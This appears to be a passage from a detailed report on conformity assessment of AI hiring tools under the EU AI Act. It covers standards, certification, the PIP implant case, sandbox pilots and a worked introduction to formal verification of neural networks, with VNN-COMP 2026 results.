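Layered standards are a way round the problem. A horizontal standard would prescribe how to define a metric, select test data and report results, and a sector standard would fill in the values. For recruitment, the sector layer could require providers to report recall separately for each group, on recent applicants for the same kind of job, with a minimum level and a maximum gap. An assessor would then have something to check that the provider had not chosen for itself. (A regulator could also set a maximum failure rate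 directly, without waiting for a standard.)

This seems the most promising answer, though it would be slow. The Commission's 2025 request is organised around articles of the Act, and the horizontal standards have already taken more than three years. The people who know most about testing hiring tools tend to work for companies that sell them and would gain from a low pass mark. Providers could also tune their products to a published test. But even without sector figures, a horizontal standard could remove the worst abuses by requiring providers to report several metrics side by side and compare each with a trivial baseline, such as a program that rejects every applicant. That would also fit the Commission's checklist better than a standard that left the metric, the data and the threshold to the provider.

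### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence of

Many companies will offer customers a different document, a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 international standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. A certification body audits the organisation and certifies that its management system meets the standard. The certificate may be good evidence that the provider of the hiring tool assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its procedures. But it is not a test result for the tool, and the certification body could issue it without finding out how many suitable women score below the cut-off.

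Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation and its objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one of 300 good candidates does little harm to the employer, even though the rejected candidate may lose a career.

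EN 18286 is based on the Act's idea of risk and gives a presumption of conformity, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. But both are standards for an organisation's management system, so a buyer who is shown a certificate for either one should still ask for the tool's test results.

### Who writes the standards

Whoever drafts a standard on accuracy or data partly decides what the law requires in practice, and the membership of JTC 21 is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had counted 143 committee members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies (55% together). Civil society had 9%, while Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, based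 on a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025.

The two counts may differ less than they appear to, since someone counted as an independent expert in one could be counted as a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics of its own. It also defended a central role for industry, arguing that drafting takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Other interests also have a real role. A small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed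 to that standard from the beginning.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group argued that the drafting should therefore be open too, with public minutes and a list of the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes earlier would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On that reading, the public has a right to see the text only after the drafting is over, although anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

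In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), called for a meeting to explore whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. Her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. Her office published the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act on it. If CEN and CENELEC keep to their timetable,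 they will have finished most of the first set of standards before any change in their procedures takes effect.

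## What pilots and earlier product sectors show about conformity assessment

The AI Act's conformity assessment has no track record yet, so the evidence comes from trial runs on a few AI systems, interviews with people who work on certification, and medical devices, which have gone through similar EU procedures since the 1990s.

### Applying the Act to real systems

Buscemi and colleagues tried out the mapping of the Act into 66 methods of checking on one system. The software, under development at the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. They found a use for about two-thirds of the methods. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests with simulated attacks and heavy network traffic, while others are instructions or plans, such as recording who may authorise deployment. No entry gives a detection rate or a verdict. The trial shows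 that engineers can link the Act's requirements to a real system, but not that an assessor could decide from the result whether the system complies.

The trial also did not require anyone to decide which groups of people to compare or how large a gap to accept, which is the hardest question for a hiring tool. Under fairness in data, the developers had balanced the types of attack in their dataset. The assessment they tried may not even be required, since Jacobs and colleagues point out that no AI Act procedure yet applies to safety components of vehicles.

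*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to hiring, because one of the two open-source systems it studies ranks CVs. The other outlines anatomy in medical scans and estimates body statistics. The paper's software, TERE4AI, uses a language model to extract facts from a system's documentation. A fixed program works out the risk level from those facts, and the language model then writes requirements tailored to the system. Of the 44 facts that the program looks for, 38 were missing from the CV ranker's documentation and 39 from the scan software's.

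Five researchers in AI ethics reviewed the results. All five considered the CV ranker high-risk, as TERE4AI did. For the scan software, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had picked that system partly because its classification was contestable, so such disagreements may be uncommon. But classification is the first step under the Act, and reviewers with the same files disagreed about whether a company could sell the product at all.

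The reviewers also rated 37 of the 250 requirements that TERE4AI wrote. A majority gave all 37 a high score for correctness and completeness, but agreement was slightly below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was mostly because nearly every score was a 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little variation for measuring agreement. The high scores therefore do not show that the reviewers could tell a good requirement from a weak one. The reviewers also weren't judging whether the CV ranker met the requirements. Five of the 18 requirements sampled for it name program files that none of the reviewers opened.

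### Would two assessors reach the same verdict?

The best evidence on this comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which uses fictional systems. The researchers found little or no public technical documentation of the kind the Act requires, so they had a language model write 120 excerpts of it for invented high-risk systems, some of them for hiring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, on risk management, data, logging, human oversight or accuracy. Six people with legal training, ranging from students to qualified lawyers, rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three people rating each excerpt.

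Alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two reviewers caused much of the disagreement. One tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high, so a provider's score could depend heavily on which of them it got. Without these two reviewers, alpha rises to 0.786. The reviewers disagreed most about data and accuracy, two areas where the Act sets no pass mark. For one credit-scoring system, one reviewer rated compliance on risk management very unlikely (1) and two rated it very likely (5).

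Real assessors might agree more often, because they can ask questions. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. Asking questions would resolve disagreements about what a provider did more readily than disagreements about whether it did enough.

Ten language models rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human reviewers, with ratings within one point of their median on all but seven of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini scored above the human median on 54% of excerpts and below it on fewer than 2%. These are 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. Still, under internal control, nothing obvious stops a provider from trying several models and keeping the most generous rating.

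### What the sandboxes have produced

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop or test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every EU country must have at least one for AI by August 2027. A company that completes the programme receives an exit report, but this does not bring a presumption of conformity, as Ahern (2025) notes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. She also found little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, even in finance, where regulators have run them since 2016.

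Spain's sandbox is the largest trial so far. According to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), it drew 44 applications and 11 systems completed it. AESIA (2025) had reported that the providers of twelve high-risk systems, from six sectors including employment, went through simulated conformity assessments. These simulations are the closest yet to what the hiring tool's provider will have to do. The ministry's announcement gives no results, such as how many systems would have passed or which requirements caused trouble. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* describes the sandbox as a "theoretical testing environment" focused on training and advice. The sandbox's main public product is a set of guides, which may help providers but do not show how well the assessments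 worked.

Germany ran a smaller pilot and reported on it more candidly. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) describes about five months of work with two medical-device companies. Nobody tested either product, because both were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. Most of the effort went into legal questions, especially how the AI Act overlaps with medical-device and data protection law. The final report recommends checking that suitable data exist before admitting a project. Tests of a hiring tool could easily run into the same problem, because checking for discrimination requires sensitive information about applicants that an employer may never have collected.

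In Luxembourg, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) built software, described in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, that gathers results from different testing tools into one format, because regulators otherwise receive outputs that they cannot easily compare. The software contributed to an official exit report in one live pilot. The developers report that this pilot partly exercised three of the eleven features they consider necessary and did not use five others.

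Common formats will not settle what counts as a good result. In *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a team that includes an official of the European AI Office finds no consensus on the thresholds for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability in a given context, and expects much of conformity assessment to depend on expert judgement instead. Given how far the reviewers in *AIReg-Bench* differed, this reliance on judgement is a reason to publish sandbox results in detail, including the disagreements. Otherwise each country's experts will develop their own idea of what is acceptable.

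### What practitioners expect

Interviews can show what people in the field find difficult, but not whether assessment works. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises two German studies. One is based on 15 interviews with experts in certification and in explainable AI (methods that show which inputs influenced a model's output). The other drew on further interviews and on work with companies in the car, finance and food industries, but the summary gives no sample size.

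The companies asked for specific tools, instructions and clear performance thresholds. Many already used a German assessment catalogue of about 160 pages, which they found too long and better suited to a final check than to development. The experts thought explanation methods were useful for spotting errors such as bias, but did not believe these methods could establish whether a model is safe to use. They had more hope for formal verification and for models whose reasoning is transparent by design. Fresz and colleagues conclude that certification in the near future will rely mainly on examining how a company built its system.

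Early cost estimates suggest the same. Marino and colleagues cite 2021 estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system. In that time, an assessor could read the hiring tool's file and question a few engineers, but could hardly collect new applications and retest the network.

### A certified company that sold fraudulent implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system under a procedure called full quality assurance. Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors a version of that procedure. The PIP case is therefore evidence about the stricter of the Act's two routes, the one that hiring tools don't have to follow.

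In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had received the company's implants. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined, though purchase records or a laboratory test could have revealed the industrial silicone. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect business records or examine devices, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

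EU lawmakers responded by tightening the rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and normally test samples of the product. Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention unannounced visits.

A dishonest AI provider could do what PIP did and submit one model for assessment while selling another. This should be easier to catch than a change of silicone, because an assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model's file and compare it with the file a customer is running, although every retraining would change the fingerprint. Selective testing would be harder to detect. If the provider of the hiring tool ran twenty tests and filed only the best three, the documents would be misleading even though the results in them were accurate.

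The bigger difference is how the harm is discovered. Surgeons noticed that implants had ruptured, and their reports helped to bring in the inspectors. Medical-device regulation relies heavily on such reports to catch what the assessment missed. Recruitment has no good equivalent. An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly scores at 62 receives a rejection and has nothing to report.

### Faults that appear after approval

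PIP was a deliberate fraud, so it shows little about how assessment deals with honest companies. Hwang and colleagues (2016) provide broader evidence in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, from 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Of those approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. At the time, EU notified bodies generally asked for less clinical evidence than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency. The comparison cannot separate the effect of weaker evidence from the effect of private assessors, and companies may have launched their riskier products in Europe first. It also predates the stricter EU rules.

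The clearest figures on medical devices that contain AI come from the United States. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 such devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many such devices reach the US market without a clinical trial, because the manufacturer only has to show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product.

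Some of the 94% of devices without a recall may also work badly, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault. A hospital can discover a missed tumour through a later biopsy, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A low number of reported failures would therefore be much weaker evidence of quality for hiring tools than for scanners.

### How the criticism of the Act's procedures holds up

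Jacobs and colleagues argue for repeatedly assessing both the product and the organisation, partly because feedback loops can make a system more biased over time. For example, if the hiring tool learns from the careers of people it helped to select, each retraining could reinforce patterns in its earlier selections, and an assessment before the first sale would miss this.

The record on medical devices supports most of the argument. Early recalls suggest that important faults often appear only in use, after a one-off examination is over. The PIP case shows why auditing the organisation cannot replace examining the product. But TÜV Rheinland returned eight times, so repeat visits are not enough if the company knows when they will happen and the auditor looks only at what it is shown. Jacobs and colleagues emphasise continuing surveillance more than unannounced visits, but the case suggests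 that the Act needs both.

They are also right to care about who does the auditing. European accreditation bodies recommend that notified bodies under Annex VII meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a body accredited only to audit management systems would lack the competence to assess the technology. An auditor who specializes in company procedures could approve the hiring tool's testing policy without noticing that the test data contained hardly any women.

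The evidence is weaker on whether the provider of a hiring tool should have to use a notified body at all. No study compares AI systems that went through internal control with similar systems assessed by outsiders. PIP had an outside assessor, and it is unlikely that it would have behaved better without one. The reviewers in *AIReg-Bench* had no stake in the result and still disagreed, so independence alone would not make verdicts consistent. Outside assessment would probably help most if the assessor could arrive unannounced, run its own tests on the model in use, and apply thresholds that the provider had not set.

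## How a proof about a neural network is constructed

Reviewers with legal training can read the same file and disagree about whether a hiring tool complies. A proof removes that kind of disagreement once someone has stated a property exactly, because the property either holds for every input in the chosen set or fails for at least one. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula made of simple arithmetic, even if its weights are hard to interpret.

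### The network as a function

A network passes a list of numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In many of the networks that researchers verify, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU unit is active when its total is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when its total is negative, which it replaces with 0. Without ReLUs or something like them, the whole network would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and proving things about it would be easy. With them, the weighted sum that the network computes depends on which units are active, and that varies with the input.

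In a set of lecture slides, Bollig (2025), in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI*, gives a tiny network that decides who gets a job interview. It takes two numbers from a CV, x₁ and x₂, and has three ReLU units:

z₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.20x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(−0.10x₁ + 1.13x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.24z₁ + 0.84z₂ + 0.97z₃ + 0.07

Applicants with y of at least 5 get an interview. In the slides, the network replaces a hand-written rule that used the larger of the two numbers, and its results are often close to that rule's. An applicant with the numbers 4 and 9 scores 9.03, and one with 3 and 2 scores 3.05. But an applicant with 4.6 and 0 scores 5.03 and gets an interview, while one with 4.6 and 4.6 scores 4.64 and doesn't, because the higher second number lowers the score.

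### Stating what to prove

If D is the set of inputs to cover and P now stands for the set of acceptable outputs, the verification problem described earlier becomes a single line:

for every x in D, f(x) is in P.

For the applicant who scored 74, D is the set of permitted variations on her application, and P is the set of scores at or above the cut-off.

Most tools look for a counterexample, an x in D whose output lies outside P. If they can rule out every such x, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a specification file in the field's annual competition describes a counterexample. The result "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

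The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take a classifier that computes one output fᵢ for each class i and picks the class with the highest. It is locally robust at an input x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x₀).

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input, so D is a box around x₀ that extends a distance ε both ways along each axis. "Argmax" is the class with the highest output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a stricter condition that compares the network's answer with the correct label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout D meets the condition above but fails theirs.

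For the hiring tool, the two classes could be "above the cut-off" and "below the cut-off". Its provider would first have to put all the features on a common scale, because one ε applies to all of them. The choice of scale would change what the proof shows, since the same ε could allow a career gap to change by a month on one scale and by a year on another.

### A small proof

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

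y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The task is to prove that y is always above 0. (A similar pair of units serves as the demonstration network in Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), *Reluplex*, which describes an influential early verifier.)

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out the range of each unit in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting both from 1.5 gives a y between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't establish the sign of y. For y to reach −0.5, both units would have to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval propagation doesn't rule this out because it tracks each unit's range separately.

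Straight lines keep that connection. If z lies between −1 and 1, then

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2,

because this line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. Applying it to each unit gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The two right-hand sides add up to 1 because x cancels out. So y is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which completes the proof.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 also works. When x is 0 or more, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = 1.5 − x, which has a minimum of 0.5 at x = 1. When x is 0 or less, y = 1.5 + x, which also has a minimum of 0.5, at x = −1. The calculation is exact on each half because neither unit switches between active and inactive there.

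### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation extends the straight-line method to a whole network. For a unit whose total z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the lower line, the tool can choose any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. It carries these lines forward through the layers as formulas in the original inputs, so terms can cancel as x did above. It ends with two linear formulas, one below the network's output throughout D and one above it. The tool can quickly find the minimum and maximum of a linear formula over a box.

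The bounds loosen as the layers add up. One of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. A unit in the second hidden layer receives the total

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 8 for this total, and linear bounds give 7. The true maximum is 6. Neither method could prove that the total stays below 6.5, even though that is true.

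The tool can close the gap by splitting the inputs into those that activate the first unit and those that don't. The linear bound then drops to exactly 6 in both cases. Splitting on the second unit instead leaves the bound at 7. A poor split can therefore double the work without tightening the bound, which is why developers put so much effort into choosing where to split.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The tool computes bounds for the whole of D and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits D into two parts, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing a ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other, and computes new bounds for each part. It discards the parts where it has proved the property and keeps splitting the rest. Most tools also search for a counterexample, since finding one ends the work immediately. For a ReLU network, fixing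 ReLUs must eventually settle the question, because once every ReLU is fixed the network is a plain weighted sum.

Today's leading tools are based on this combination of linear bounds and splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs it on graphics processors and tunes the slopes of the lower lines during the computation. The French tool PyRAT mostly splits inputs on small networks and ReLU units on larger ones. It also uses zonotopes, symmetrical many-sided shapes that, like the lines, record how quantities vary together.

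### Exact encodings and the three possible answers

A tool can describe each ReLU exactly instead of approximating it, then pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, for example, combines either/or logic with arithmetic. The tool gives it each ReLU as a rule: if z is at least 0, the output is z, and otherwise it is 0.

The other common encoding is mixed-integer programming, which allows inequalities over ordinary numbers and variables that must be whole numbers. For a unit with total z and output a, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the constraints

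a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), where δ is 0 or 1.

The constraints force a to equal z when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. To prove the small example, we add the requirement y ≤ 0, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. There are none, so y is always above 0. This encoding is also closely related to the straight lines. If l = −1, u = 1 and δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities become a ≤ δ and a ≤ z + 1 − δ. Adding them gives a ≤ (z + 1)/2, the same upper line as before.

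Standard solvers did not work well on these encodings at first. Katz and colleagues tested several on eight simple problems involving small aircraft-control networks, with a four-hour limit. Two SMT solvers solved two problems each, two others solved none, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight. It lets a candidate solution violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violating units one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repeated repairs have failed.

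Whatever its method, a verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete when used alone, as the −0.5 in the small example showed. Branch and bound over ReLU units can be both sound and complete in theory, but rounding errors in computer arithmetic can make a tool unsound in practice.

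A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, because an assessor only has to run the network once on the input. To accept a proof, the assessor must trust the verifier, rerun the job with a different one, or have the verifier produce a proof record that another program can check. An unknown result is not evidence of a fault, but a provider that reports only its successes should also state how many verification queries it ran.

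### Why some proofs take too long

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, in the sense that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

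The proof turns a standard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0, so a single ReLU can evaluate a clause. For "not C", the network uses 1 − c. It then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is true. A tool that could quickly decide, for any network, whether the output can reach a given value could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

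Network inputs can be fractions, so the construction also needs extra units that push each input towards 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in that part of the proof, and a gap in the argument that a computer can always check a proposed counterexample quickly. They repaired both, so the conclusion still holds. They also showed that the problem is this hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The 2026 competition includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with known answers, to catch verifiers that make mistakes.

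Strictly speaking, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary task. It is harder to document because a counterexample is one short list of numbers, while a proof may have to cover a huge number of cases.

In the worst case, a tool that splits on every unit faces 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a small network of 300 units. The number of inputs that can vary also matters. One simple method goes through every region of the input space on which the network is a single weighted sum. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has on the order of nᵈ such regions, so 100 units give about 10,000 regions if two inputs vary and 10²⁰ if ten do. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method can do essentially better in the worst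 case if a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT holds.

The hiring tool's provider can therefore make a proof feasible by letting only a few features vary. Narrow ranges also help, because more units then stay active or stay inactive throughout D and need no splitting. Both restrictions weaken the claim, however. A proof about one applicant's career gap and test result may take seconds, but it doesn't apply to other applicants.

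Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the hard cases do not depend on perfectly aligned weights. Under another standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier can have a reasonable expected running time on every network, even after someone adds a small random error to each weight. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary designs to be difficult, and Soltanalian notes that it does not show typical trained networks to be hard. A provider therefore cannot predict from theory how long its own proof will take, and no tool will come with a guarantee of finishing in time.

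### Rules for an aircraft

Local robustness compares an input with its neighbours and requires no knowledge of what the network is for. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe properties that do require this knowledge as domain-specific. Their main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

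ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, its designers trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

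Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The third covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching. In this case, D contains every input for which

- the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away;
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading is almost opposite to the drone's own;
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

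P contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved that the output always falls in P for all 42 networks tested. The result is narrow because, at these speeds, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and the property does not cover what the network advises ten seconds earlier.

Reluplex ran out of time on the seventh property, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. It found a counterexample to the eighth, where a network's advice differed from the lookup table. The researchers had already seen signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and they said that retraining would address it.

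The second property, the most instructive for compliance, states that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the specification. A counterexample shows that a network and a specification conflict, and someone then has to decide which to change. A hiring tool provider who makes that decision alone will often find it cheaper to change the specification.

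People who know recruitment could write similar rules for the hiring tool. One rule might be that more relevant experience never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. Bollig's small network breaks a rule of this kind, because an applicant lost the interview when the second number was raised.

### Changing only the sex field

Individual fairness, in the sense used here, means that changing only the sex field never changes the score. Write an application as (s, r), where s is the entry in the sex field and r stands for everything else. Let S be the set of possible entries and R the set of combinations of other details that the proof should cover. The property is then

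for every r in R and every s and s′ in S, f(s, r) = f(s′, r).

A provider might prefer to allow a small difference δ:

|f(s, r) − f(s′, r)| ≤ δ.

However, a single point can change the decision for an applicant at the cut-off. To protect the decision itself, the provider could instead prove that f(s, r) is at least 70 exactly when f(s′, r) is.

All these versions compare two runs of the network. A verifier can join two copies of the network, give both the same r but different entries for sex, and bound the difference between their scores. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and D is no longer a small box around one person. Katz and colleagues proposed this arrangement for proving robustness over all inputs at once, but managed such proofs only for small networks. The competition's older specification language could not express a comparison between two runs, but a new version released in 2026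 can.

Suppose the score depended only on the career gap g, from 0 to 24 months, and on sex, with s = 0 for men and s = 1 for women:

score = 80 − ReLU(g − 12 + 6s).

Men lose a point for each month beyond twelve, and women for each month beyond six. A man's score minus that of a woman with the same gap is

ReLU(g − 6) − ReLU(g − 12).

Linear bounds show that this difference is never more than 9 points. If the provider had chosen a limit of 10, the proof would be complete. With a limit of 7, a verifier using only linear bounds would return "unknown", but a split at g = 6 lowers the bound to 6, the true maximum difference, and completes the proof. With a limit of 5, the verifier would find a counterexample, such as a gap of twelve months, for which a man scores 80 and a woman 74. A tester whose sample contained only gaps of up to six months would find no difference.

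Choosing R is difficult because it should contain realistic applicants, but as Cordeiro and colleagues note, there is usually no precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in use. If R includes a 22-year-old with thirty years of experience, the provider can dismiss a counterexample as impossible. If R is too narrow, the proof won't cover some people who will apply.

A provider can also pass by deleting the sex field. The score then cannot depend on it, so the property holds without any calculation. The tool could still deduct a point from every applicant for each month of career gap beyond six. If women in the applicant pool have longer gaps on average, this rule would lower their average score, even though the property would hold for every application.

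## What verification experiments have proved, and at what scale

Theory shows that some proofs about neural networks will take impossibly long, but it doesn't show which ones, so the practical limits have to be found by experiment. The largest public record of these experiments is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The 2026 edition, which Ladner and colleagues helped to organise, had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (the numbers set during training) to 138 million.

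### The 2026 competition

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, a set of related problems, scores 100.

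The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | Rules for the advice given | 139 | 47 | 0 |
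| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded errors; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | Label survives pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | Label survives pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ViT (images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
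| Traffic signs (images) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 problems undecided on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Difficulty also depends on how much a property allows the input to change, and some of the VGGNet16 problems alter only a single pixel.

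The 94% depends on the choice of problems, so it doesn't estimate how often proof attempts succeed in general. Nearly a third of the regular-track problems come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, while the proposers of several image benchmarks removed problems that a basic method could solve. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered as a baseline, is a better guide to what a non-specialist could achieve. It looks for a counterexample, computes linear bounds without splitting the problem, and then stops. It decided 1,551 problems (46%).

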